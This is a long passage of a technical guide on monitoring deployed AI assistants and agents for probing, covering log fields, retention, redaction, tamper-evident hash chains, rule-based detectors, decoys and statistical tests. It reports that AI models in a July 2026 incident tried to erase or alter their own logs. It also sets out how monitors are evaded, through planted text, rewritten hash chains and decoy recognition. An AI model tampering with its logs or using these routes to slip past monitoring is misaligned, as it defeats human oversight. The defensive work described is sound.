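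The draft's main compromise is to log hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a completely different one. A log of hashes can therefore reveal a broken client that repeats one message all night, or a scanner that sends "hi" to dozens of models. But it will miss someone who rewords a refused request, because each version has an unrelated hash.

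ATLAS and the OWASP draft differ most over requests that look harmless at first. Customer 208's message scored 0.31, so under the draft's rule the log would probably keep no text for event 1. If the application began storing text only when the output check blocked the draft answer, the investigator would have the answer but not the question, and she couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for the address or the model had included it unprompted. ATLAS's approach avoids this problem but requires storing every customer's messages, including the great majority that nobody will need to investigate. It seems better for detecting probing, since safeguards often miss the early attempts. A company could also store all text for a short time and delete it if it triggers no safeguard.

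ETSI's standard is less specific about fields but carries more formal weight. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. It requires ("shall") system operators, ETSI's term for organisations that deploy an AI system, to log system and user actions to support investigations. It only recommends ("should") that they analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches, so an insurer could meet the logging requirement without analysing its logs. It also recommends, but does not require, that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts. The insurer would count as both operator and developer because it built its own application.

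The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not listed the fields a log should contain. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They conclude that good practice, tested methods and even a shared vocabulary are still at an early stage. They also list logging across distributed infrastructure as a difficulty. The example shows this on a small scale, since its six events could come from a website, a document store, a provider, a customer database and a letter server, each with its own clock and format.

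### What default settings leave out

In OpenTelemetry's conventions, the event that holds the details of inputs and outputs is opt-in. There are good privacy reasons for this, but a company that uses a standard logging library's default settings may record times, model names and error types but none of the text. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems, says support for the event varies between programming languages, so turning it on may not be enough. For customer 208's request, a log without content might show a few successful model calls in eight seconds and no mention of customer 731.

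Field names may differ even within one company. OpenTelemetry tells makers of logging tools built on version 1.36.0 or earlier of its draft conventions to keep that version as the default and offer the newest fields as an opt-in setting. Two applications can therefore record the same event differently, and a search written for one may find nothing in the other.

Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models from several companies, has a similar problem. The log contains an answer in one piece if the application waits for the complete text, but may contain a series of fragments if the application streams the answer, displaying it as the model writes it. Splunk, which sells log-search software, warns that a rule that searches only one fixed place in the log may miss streamed answers and tool calls. Many agent programs use streaming, so such a rule could work well for simple chatbots but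 fail for the systems that can do the most damage.

A company can find most of these gaps with a simple test. A member of staff asks the assistant for the file of an invented customer, and a colleague who wasn't told the details tries to rebuild the trace from the log. If the colleague can't work out who asked, which tools the model called and why the request failed, an investigator won't be able to after a real incident.

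### The logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance. A support assistant that answers questions about claims would probably fall outside that class.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance. For these systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, developers must work out which fields serve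 the article's purposes. The article has no explicit rule about denied requests, although a long series of them could well point to a risk.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An insurer that builds a pricing system on another company's model could therefore be both provider and deployer.

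These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, the Act sets no minimum period for keeping the insurer's logs, though data-protection law may already limit how long the insurer can keep customers' messages.

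## Protecting the logs and the people in them

The full log of customer 208's request contains her remark about her mother's claim and customer 731's address. If she had pasted her password into the chat, the log would contain that too. Employees put trade secrets into their prompts, such as unreleased code or the terms of a takeover offer. At 40,000 requests a day, the log soon becomes one of the most sensitive databases the insurer owns. But without the text of the requests, an investigator has only times, user numbers and error codes, and can't tell what anyone was testing.

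The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats network security as a legitimate interest that can justify using personal data in such a log, as long as the use is strictly necessary and proportionate. Companies must also collect no more personal data than they need and delete it when they no longer need it. Health data requires a further justification beyond a legitimate interest, so the insurer can't log the details of medical claims just by citing security. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period, so the insurer has to choose one and defend it, unless another law sets a minimum, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems.

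### Removing names and secrets

Redaction means removing the sensitive parts of a text before storing it or showing it to a reviewer. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model that marks eight kinds of text to redact, including names, addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, removes access keys and user identities from its agents' traces but tries to preserve the patterns that matter for safety.

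Redaction can hide those patterns. If a filter replaces both 208 and 731 with "account number", a reviewer can't see that one customer's request led to a search of another customer's letters. If it replaces every key with the same placeholder, the scanner that tried 40 different keys on Zenity's honeypots would look like a client retrying one key. The usual remedy is to give each value its own placeholder, so that 208 becomes "account A" and 731 becomes "account B" throughout the trace. The reviewer can then see the mismatch without knowing who either customer is. Filters also make mistakes, so they will leave some names in the log and remove some harmless text.

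A pseudonymous identifier is a placeholder for a user that stays the same throughout the log. It shouldn't be a plain hash of the user's email address, because anyone with the staff list could hash every address and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. The insurer could give the key to two people in its data-protection office, who would reveal a name only when a reviewer had a good reason to ask. The GDPR still treats the log as personal data as long as the insurer can reverse the pseudonyms.

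Pseudonyms weaken detection little if they don't change. If the insurer changes the key every month for extra privacy, a clerk with three denials in late May and three in early June looks like two clerks with three denials each. Under the illustrative numbers used earlier, six independent denials in a row give a 99.9% probability of probing, but three give only 25%.

### How long to keep the text, and who may read it

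Deleting text early limits the damage from a leak, but it also helps people who probe slowly. Suppose someone sends one refused request a week. A seven-day log holds one of these requests at a time, while a 30-day log holds at least four. With the same illustrative numbers, and ignoring allowed requests, the probability that this person is probing is 0.15% based on the shorter log and at least 84% based on the longer one.

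A common compromise is to delete most text quickly and keep flagged sessions for longer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes such a policy for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November 2026. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep them. The policy also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

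Flags often come late. If a detector flags a clerk's eleventh attempt on day 35, the text of his earliest attempts is already gone. The insurer can limit the loss by saving all of the account's remaining sessions as soon as the detector flags one. It can also keep a monthly count of each account's denials, sorted by reason, for much longer than the text. The counts would show that the clerk had been getting denials since spring, though not what he had tried.

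The log also needs protection from the insurer's own staff. A manager might want to read what the clerk asks the assistant about his own health. The insurer can let only a few named reviewers open sessions, and record each time they do. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data it retains under its 30-day policy. Restricting access doesn't reduce what automatic detectors can find, but flagged sessions will wait longer for review if only three people can open them.

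### Showing reviewers only aggregates

A provider can also keep the text but show its staff only summaries of groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to do this. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. A program then groups descriptions with similar meanings into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes clusters whose summaries contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

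The same steps that protect privacy would hide a lone prober. A clerk's eleven attempts might form a cluster too small to keep, or be grouped into a large one about insurance claims. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

For safety investigations, Anthropic ran Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and could link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff could see these results, so users' privacy depended mainly on restricted access rather than on aggregation. The analysis excluded some customers with zero-retention contracts.

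Aggregates are more useful for finding faults in the detectors. Anthropic clustered conversations that its classifiers had flagged and found frequent false positives on job applications and on the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 the company let three outside research groups use it to study roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic reports that a badly worded research question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed the categories that described how users had got round its safeguards. That was sensible for a public release, but someone studying probing would most want to see those categories.

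### When the provider keeps no text

Some companies don't want their provider to keep any text. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider discards the text after processing each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible customers, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* notes that some features aren't eligible, and that data an agent sends to outside tools falls under the policies of the companies that run them.

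A provider that keeps no text can still check each request as it arrives. Since the application usually resends the whole conversation with each request, the provider may notice that someone has repeatedly reworded a refused request in one chat. But it will miss the pattern if the person opens a new chat for every attempt.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention policy in June 2026. Its paper *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies the policy on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time. Forrester says the policy overrode existing zero-retention contracts for traffic to the models concerned. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept.

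OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded with systems that can leave the text with the customer and have software search it for misuse. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the text stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, such as repeated attempts to test the safeguards. If they find one, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but none of the text, and uses this to decide whether to act. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it, and may choose to share text with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

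With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent traffic. Flags go directly to the customer's staff, and Anthropic says none of its employees need to review them.

Both systems give the customer more of the work. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's view that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. He thinks zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer. This could suit the insurer, which knows that the clerk works in motor claims and has no reason to open medical files. It works badly if the customer is the prober, because a criminal with a business account would hold the only full record of his own probing and would be unlikely to hand it over. OpenAI reduces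 this risk by offering zero retention only to eligible customers.

Limited signals may also make it harder to find one person who attacks many companies. If someone tries the same trick on forty companies' assistants, OpenAI might receive forty alerts in the same category, but without the text of the messages, its staff couldn't check whether the wording was the same.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August 2026 that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false positives. OpenAI's announcement also didn't explain how its software could search text that its staff can't decrypt. One possible method is confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't inspect. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, discusses using this method for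 safety checks in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

Neither system was in general use by late November 2026. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, only a small group of companies had Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's system was in beta. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

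### Keeping the log out of reach

If the insurer holds its own log, a clerk who can write to the log server could delete the records of his refused requests, and an agent that can edit files could alter the log. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July 2026 incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but none of the attempts it observed affected what its graders or monitors saw.

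The log should be in separate storage, under an account that the agent doesn't control. The agent's machine needs a credential that can add records but can't read, change or delete them. Many storage services can also lock records for a fixed period, during which even an administrator can't delete them. An intruder who takes over the machine can still stop sending records or send false ones, but can't change what the machine has already sent. Other systems should keep their own logs. If the customer database records every query, for example, an agent that controls its own machine still leaves evidence there.

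The credentials for the monitoring system need similar protection. A key that lets someone search the logs or silence alerts shouldn't be on any machine the agent can reach, or in a password store it can open. The July 2026 break-ins included the theft of monitoring credentials. An intruder with such a key may be able to see which actions raised alerts, and so learn what the defences detect without further probing.

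The insurer can reconcile a log that nobody can delete with its duty to delete personal data by encrypting each session's text with a different key and storing the keys elsewhere. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, which leaves the record in the log but makes the text unreadable.

### A chain of three records

A hash chain lets an investigator check whether someone has changed a log. The logger computes each record's hash from the record's content and the hash of the record before it. Here are three records from customer 208's session, with invented hashes shortened to three characters:

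| Record | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File tool, customer 731: denied | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | Letter search, customer 731: two letters | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | Draft answer: blocked | e40 | 2b9 |

If someone changes 731 to 208 in record 2 to make the search look legitimate, the correct hash for that record becomes 95d. If they leave the old hash, e40, in place, it won't match the altered content. If they replace it with 95d, record 3 will still list e40 as the previous hash. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3 would then follow a record whose hash is 7c1, not e40.

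However, someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash from record 2 onwards. The chain would be consistent again, but its last hash would change, perhaps from 2b9 to f06. They could also delete record 3, and the remaining two records would still match. To catch these changes, the logger has to regularly send the latest hash and the number of records to a separate system that this person can't alter. An investigator can then compare the log with the saved values.

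Changes to records written since the last copy may still go unnoticed. The attack on Hugging Face averaged one action every 22 seconds. At that rate, hourly copies would leave the records of up to about 160 actions unprotected, compared with two or three if copies were made every minute.

A hash chain can't show whether a record was true when the logger wrote it, because an intruder who controls the logger can give a false record a correct hash. If the insurer encrypts the text, the logger should hash the encrypted version, so that investigators can still check the chain after the insurer destroys a key.

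### Gaps in the log

An intruder who can't change the log may try to turn it off. The insurer should set an alert for any unplanned change that disables logging, reduces what it covers or shortens the retention period. Few people have a reason to make such changes, so these alerts should be rare. The program that sends them has to run on a different machine from the logger, since an intruder who stops the logger could otherwise stop the alerts too.

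A lack of records is harder to interpret when traffic is low. Suppose the assistant receives two requests a minute on average at night, and they arrive independently. About 13.5% of minutes will then have no requests, so an alert for every empty minute would go off about 65 times in an eight-hour night. Ten empty minutes in a row would almost never happen by chance, but waiting that long gives an intruder ten minutes without an alert. The "still running" records described earlier solve this problem because they don't depend on traffic.

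These records won't reveal an intruder who removes only certain events before they reach storage, but comparing separate logs might. If the customer database recorded 5,210 queries from the assistant yesterday and the assistant's log contains 5,198, the insurer has 12 queries to explain. Some may be automatic retries, or queries made just before midnight that the two systems assigned to different days.

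### Text that can mislead a reviewer

Much of the text in a log comes from the people and agents being monitored, so it may be false or written to influence whoever reads it. This is a particular problem when a language model summarises sessions or ranks alerts, because it may treat text in the log as instructions. Writing text to exploit this is a form of prompt injection aimed at the monitoring system.

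Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, added misleading conversations to a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted. The experiment tested privacy rather than intruder detection, but the planted text got past several models in a row, including one that checked summaries for private details. An outside audit of Anthropic's real system had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't adequately consider people who plant conversations. They say Clio's privacy therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, potentially millions, and they cite a claim that malicious actors routinely do so.

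Telling the model to treat log text as data may help, but limiting what a misled model can do is safer. The model should be able to raise an alert but not close one, and it shouldn't have tools that can change the log or anyone's permissions. The insurer should also keep simple rules that count denials by their reason codes. These rules don't use the log text, so nothing a prober writes there can distort the counts.

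## Rules and decoys for restricted data and out-of-scope commands

The simplest detectors compare each logged event with a written list of what a person or program may do. They need no record of normal behaviour, so they work from an employee's first day. For each role or agent, the list sets the tools it may use, the data it may read, the allowed range of each argument and where it may send things.

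The insurer's motor claims clerks share one assistant. Each line of their scope becomes at least one rule:

| Line of the scope | What the rule looks for | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks read only their own team's claims | A denied read with the reason "no permission" | Count it |
| The same line | Denied reads of three different records by one user within ten minutes | Alert |
| Clerks have four tools: claim lookup, letter search, payment and email | A call to any other tool | Alert |
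| Payments are between £1 and £800; emails go only to the address on the claim | An amount or address outside these limits | Flag |
| The standing instructions are confidential | A request for them, or an answer that contains them | Flag the request; alert on the answer |
| Only administrators change permissions or logging | An attempt by anyone else | Alert |

One denied read is weak evidence of probing, so it only adds to a count. An attempt to change permissions or logging should trigger an alert the first time, even if it fails.

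Most of these rules compare one field with a list or a number. Requests for the standing instructions are harder to catch because they are free text. The insurer can put a random string, known as a canary token, in the instructions and search the logs for it. *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection* recommends alerts when such tokens appear in logs. The search should cover only the model's output, because the application sends the instructions, including the token, with every request. The search will miss an answer that summarises the instructions without the token.

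### Three rules and ten log lines

Suppose the insurer starts with three rules. Rule A flags denied reads of three different records by one user within ten minutes, rule B flags a tool outside the role, and rule C flags an argument outside its range. One morning the log contains these lines:

| Line | Time | Clerk | Tool call | Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:10 | 12 | Pay £4,500 on claim 5102 | Denied: above £800 | C |
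| 2 | 10:02:41 | 12 | Pay £450 on claim 5102 | Allowed | – |
| 3 | 10:04:05 | 31 | Look up claim 4417 | Allowed | – |
| 4 | 10:05:20 | 31 | Look up claim 4418 | Denied: no permission | – |
| 5 | 10:05:52 | 31 | Look up claim 4418 | Denied: no permission | – |
| 6 | 10:07:30 | 31 | Look up medical claim 6203 | Denied: no permission | – |
| 7 | 10:09:14 | 31 | Search letters on claim 4417 | Allowed | – |
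| 8 | 10:11:40 | 31 | Export the payroll | Denied: tool outside role | B |
| 9 | 10:13:02 | 31 | Look up medical claim 6204 | Denied: no permission | A |
| 10 | 10:16:48 | 31 | Search letters on claim 4418 | Allowed: two letters | – |

Line 1 is a harmless mistake. Clerk 12 typed an extra zero and corrected it 31 seconds later on the same claim. Rule C flags it anyway, so the insurer could send an alert only when a clerk tries several different amounts above the limit, as someone searching for the limit would.

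Rule A selects the lookups that failed for lack of permission, groups them by clerk, and counts the different claim numbers from the last ten minutes. Clerk 31's count is two at line 6, because line 5 repeats claim 4418. The count reaches three at line 9, after rule B has flagged the payroll export.

The letter search on line 10 does the most damage, and no rule flags it. The scope doesn't limit which claims' letters a clerk may search, so clerk 31 gets two letters about the claim he couldn't open. If the rules run on every event, an analyst has about five minutes after line 8 to stop him. If they run at 10:10 and 10:20, the first alert about him arrives after he has the letters. On that schedule, Rule A would also have to search further back than ten minutes, because at 10:20 the last ten minutes contain only one of his denied lookups.

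### Repeated requests and different targets

Elastic's published rule *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* allows for this delay by searching the last hour of logs from Amazon's Bedrock service every ten minutes. It triggers when a user gets more than three "access denied" errors for the same model. Elastic rates the alert as high severity.

Counting errors separately for each model can miss an intruder who tries many models a few times each. Similarly, if the insurer counted clerk 31's denied requests separately for each claim, his highest count would be two and no alert would follow. An intruder could try 73 blocked models, as many as the scanners on GreyNoise's honeypots tried, three times each and get 219 denials without triggering an alert. A broken program that retried one blocked model four times would trigger one. A second rule that counts distinct models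 would catch the intruder but not the broken program.

Elastic's rule for invalid requests, *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User*, counts errors across all models. It could catch the thief described earlier who tested a stolen account with deliberately invalid requests. But it requires more than three errors in one fixed time window, so three at the end of one window and three at the start of the next would not trigger it. Elastic explains that honest programmers also cause these errors, for instance by sending one model a setting that only another model accepts.

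The right threshold depends on how many people use the system. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* triggers an alert after two violations by the same user on the same model. Suppose each of the insurer's 2,000 users sends 20 requests a day to one model, and its content filter independently marks 2% of them as violations. About 6% of users would have at least two violations in a day, so a daily run of this rule would flag about 120 people. For a rule based on request volume, Elastic warns that chat applications and automated agents "will exceed any fixed threshold" and tells customers to adjust the threshold.

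### What Microsoft and Google alert on

Large cloud companies sell ready-made alerts for AI systems. Their catalogues describe what the alerts are meant to find, but these descriptions are the companies' own claims rather than measured results.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists 29 alerts, and the four closest to probing are the only ones with low severity. Two cover reconnaissance, such as attempts to extract the system's instructions, discover what the model can do or get past its guardrails. The other two cover attempts to extract an agent's hidden instructions and an application that calls a tool in an unexpected way. Attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards have medium severity, even if a filter blocks them, and any access through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, has high severity. The low ratings are reasonable for isolated events, but analysts who work through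 high-severity alerts first may not reach the early warnings until the attack is over.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists a closer match for rule A, a medium-severity detector for agents that repeatedly get "permission denied" errors while attempting changes across several services. Because it counts attempted changes, it might miss an agent that fails to read ten claims. Another detector looks for an agent that checks its own permissions. The severity is low if the agent was allowed to check and high if it wasn't, which is a sensible way to use a denial. Other detectors cover searches for passwords and keys, and port scans, in which a program tries many network connections to see which succeed. All of these detectors are previews, meaning Google has not finished testing them for general release.

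Neither company can know which claims belong to which team, so the insurer still has to write rule A itself.

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Elastic matched the attack to its existing rules. These detect forbidden requests from unusual programs, quick reads of several stored secrets, changes to an AI tool's configuration, and agents started with permission checks turned off. Elastic replayed the attack with invented data based on public accounts and does not claim that its rules cover every variation. It reports that the agent first tried to reach addresses blocked by an allowlist (a list of permitted values), then switched to reading local files. A rule on destinations could therefore have given an early warning.

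Harmless agents also switch methods after a block. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines a week of data from June 2026, collected by the company's security software. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official website. Sophos' software blocked the first download tool because attackers often misuse it, so the agent tried several variations and then another tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos plans to adjust some rules for cases like this but keep others, such as those against dumping stored passwords, which is risky whoever does it. Elastic similarly advises customers not to exempt everything an approved AI tool does.

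### Missing rules and broad permissions

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a defence that instead checks an agent's tool calls against lists of approved bank accounts, email domains and web addresses. The defence also adds three fake tools and five fake credentials. The attacks hid instructions in data that the agents read, and the defence caught 117 of the 129 that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. On that model, the approved lists triggered 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. The paper also reports that the defence caught all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but another of its tests found no successful attacks on that model, so this figure is hard to interpret.

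Some attacks written to evade the defence succeeded because of small gaps in the checks. Five got through because the model put spaces in bank account numbers, which made an exact comparison fail. In two others, the agent put stolen credentials into a password-change field that no rule checked. The insurer can avoid the spacing problem by converting numbers and addresses to a standard form before comparing them, but to close the second gap it has to anticipate that the password field needs a rule. Rassul and Rashid also note that an attacker can send data to an already approved contact without breaking any rule.

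Scopes that are too broad make harmful actions look normal. In the worked log, the insurer needs to limit the letter search to each team's claims before any rule can flag line 10. Companies often grant agents more permissions than the agents need, and Google Cloud offers a service that identifies such agents. The insurer could also review which tools and records each role has used in the past year and remove access to the rest. This would cause some inconvenience, because a clerk may need certain records only after a rare event such as a flood.

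### Decoys among real records

A decoy can catch someone whose permissions are too broad, because it raises an alert even when the system allows the request. The idea predates AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with identifying four kinds of decoy: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest later proposed storing fake passwords alongside real ones, so that anyone who steals the password file and logs in with a fake one triggers an alert.

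The insurer could add a claim by an invented customer, with a few letters attached, that no clerk has a reason to open. Suppose half of all probers eventually open it, but only one in 100,000 innocent accounts does. Opening it multiplies the odds of probing by 50,000. The earlier prior of 1 in 10,000 becomes odds of five to one, a probability of 83%, compared with only 0.15% after a single denial.

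Accidental access can weaken this evidence. A clerk who searches for a common surname may find the decoy customer in the results, and a crawler, which opens every document to build a search index, will open the decoy too. If one innocent account in 1,000 touches the decoy, the same calculation gives a probability of less than 5%. The insurer should therefore give the decoy an unusual name and alert only when someone opens the record, not when it appears in search results. It can exempt the crawler's account, but only on the crawler's usual machine, since an intruder who stole an exempt account could otherwise read decoys without triggering an alert.

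Companies' own agents cause similar accidents. Tracebit, which sells decoys, says coding agents on engineers' laptops read everything they can reach, including decoys. In *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit suggests that an attacking agent is more likely to list and read all of a company's stored secrets, while an agent fixing a fault would normally need only one. A log of the events around the decoy would help an analyst tell the two apart.

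Decoys can also be services or tools. *One for all the models out there* (2026), by Thinkst, another company that sells decoys, describes a decoy tool server that raises an alert when an agent calls one of its tools. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) recommends leaving a small text file on a shared drive that points to a decoy service. An agent that browses the drive tends to investigate the service, which reveals the agent's presence.

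Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes a real theft from the software company, which had put fake Amazon keys among its secrets. A thief stole the secrets and ran a program called TruffleHog to see which keys worked. When TruffleHog tested a fake key, Grafana received an alert. Grafana notes that TruffleHog can recognise some free decoy keys without testing them, so those keys would have given no warning.

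### The chance that an intruder touches a decoy

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a simple formula for an attacker who picks one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys:

chance of an alert = *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the chance that the detector misses a decoy the attacker has used. With 20 real keys, one decoy and a perfect detector (*β* = 0), the chance of catching an attacker who tries one key at random is 1/21, or about 5%. With 20 decoys, it is 50%. An attacker who tries more keys is easier to catch. With the single decoy, trying seven of the 21 keys at random gives a one in three chance of touching it, and trying all 21 makes it certain.

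The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell which keys are real. If a key's name or location shows whether it is real, the chance of an alert can fall close to zero. Tracebit warns that AI can quickly spot decoys that don't match their surroundings, for example because nobody has opened them for six months. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems and avoid them.

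### Tests against AI agents

In an early test, *Perry* (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to steal data ten times without decoys and ten times with each of three decoy arrangements. The model succeeded twice without decoys and never in the 30 attempts with them, when it directed about 90% of its commands at decoys. Even if decoys had no effect, there would be about a 6% chance that both thefts occurred in the group without them. The test therefore shows that the model often touched decoys, but doesn't clearly show that they prevented theft.

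Tracebit has run larger tests on an Amazon cloud account with deliberate weaknesses. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that in 951 runs with ten models, decoys warned the defender 95.9% of the time before the attack succeeded. The median warning came eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action. In *Context Bombs*, every agent that completed an attack in an account with a decoy triggered an alert. These results probably overstate how well decoys would work against an intruder with a particular target, because agents in the *Context Bombs* test were told to explore the whole account and do as much as they could. Tracebit also has a strong commercial interest in the results, and has called AI agents that carry out attacks an existential threat to companies like itself.

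Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) also tested traps designed to mislead agents, including a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Across four models, agents reached at least one target in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. This suggests that agents will avoid anything they believe is a decoy, so an agent that recognised the actual decoys would presumably avoid those too. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. OpenAI's Astra still reached a target in eight of ten runs when Tracebit used nine kinds of trap together.

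Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gives the clearest evidence of what decoys add to ordinary security. His test server leaked a real key that gave access to protected records. In two runs with decoys elsewhere on the server, the attacking agent ignored them all, read the real key and took the records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the system blocked the agent's access |
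|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts, and the decoy added detection but no measurable protection. If the insurer has to choose, it should fix the letter search before planting false letters. The high detection rate applies to a decoy placed where the agent was almost certain to look, because Ghifiardi's instructions specified which parts of the server to explore.

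A decoy can also catch a harmless agent. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched and used the decoy key instead, and lost its access. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims that calls to decoy tools with names such as "sudo_execute_raw" identify attacks with 100% precision, because no harmless request leads to them. Ghifiardi's decoy was a key rather than a tool, but his result suggests that the claim is too strong. Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o-mini, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 0.79%. They repeated the same 97 tasks five times, so the runs are weaker evidence than 485 different tasks would be.

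The insurer could estimate its own false-alarm rate by letting its agents work among decoys before they serve real customers. It should still expect some false alarms afterwards, so its automatic response should be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's system blocked only the client that used the decoy key, and only for 15 minutes.

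## Statistical tests on the activity of one account

The insurer's rule A triggers an alert after denied reads of three different records within ten minutes. It doesn't account for the clerk's other requests, so three denials count the same whether he made three requests in that time or thirty. It also never triggers for a clerk who tries to read one forbidden record an hour. Statistical tests can avoid both problems by keeping a running score for each account. They are a form of stateful detection, which evaluates each request together with earlier ones.

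### Adding up denials

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories and published a book on it in 1947. An inspector who uses it checks items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of deciding in advance how many to check.

For the insurer, the test compares two explanations of an account's log. In normal use, safeguards deny 2% of requests, and in probing they deny 30%. These are the same illustrative rates as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. Each account starts with a score of 0, and each new request changes the score:

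- A denied request adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.02) = 2.71.
- An allowed request adds ln(0.70 ÷ 0.98) = −0.34.

The score is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding these steps has the same effect as multiplying the odds. The insurer then chooses how many errors it will accept. Suppose it wants to flag at most 0.1% of normal accounts and miss at most 1% of probers. Wald's formulas give two thresholds:

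- The test ends with an alert if the score reaches ln(0.99 ÷ 0.001) = 6.90.
- It ends with a verdict of "normal" if the score falls to ln(0.01 ÷ 0.999) = −4.60.

The test continues while the score is between the thresholds. At the alert threshold of 6.90, a prober is 990 times as likely as a normal user to produce the observed sequence of denials and allowed requests. Every sequence that triggers an alert has a ratio of at least 990, which limits false alarms: normal users can trigger alerts at most 1/990 as often as probers do, or about 0.1% of the time.

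Here is the test applied to clerk 31, whose requests appeared in the log of ten lines above:

| Line | Tool call | Verdict | Step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Look up claim 4417 | Allowed | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 4 | Look up claim 4418 | Denied | +2.71 | 2.37 |
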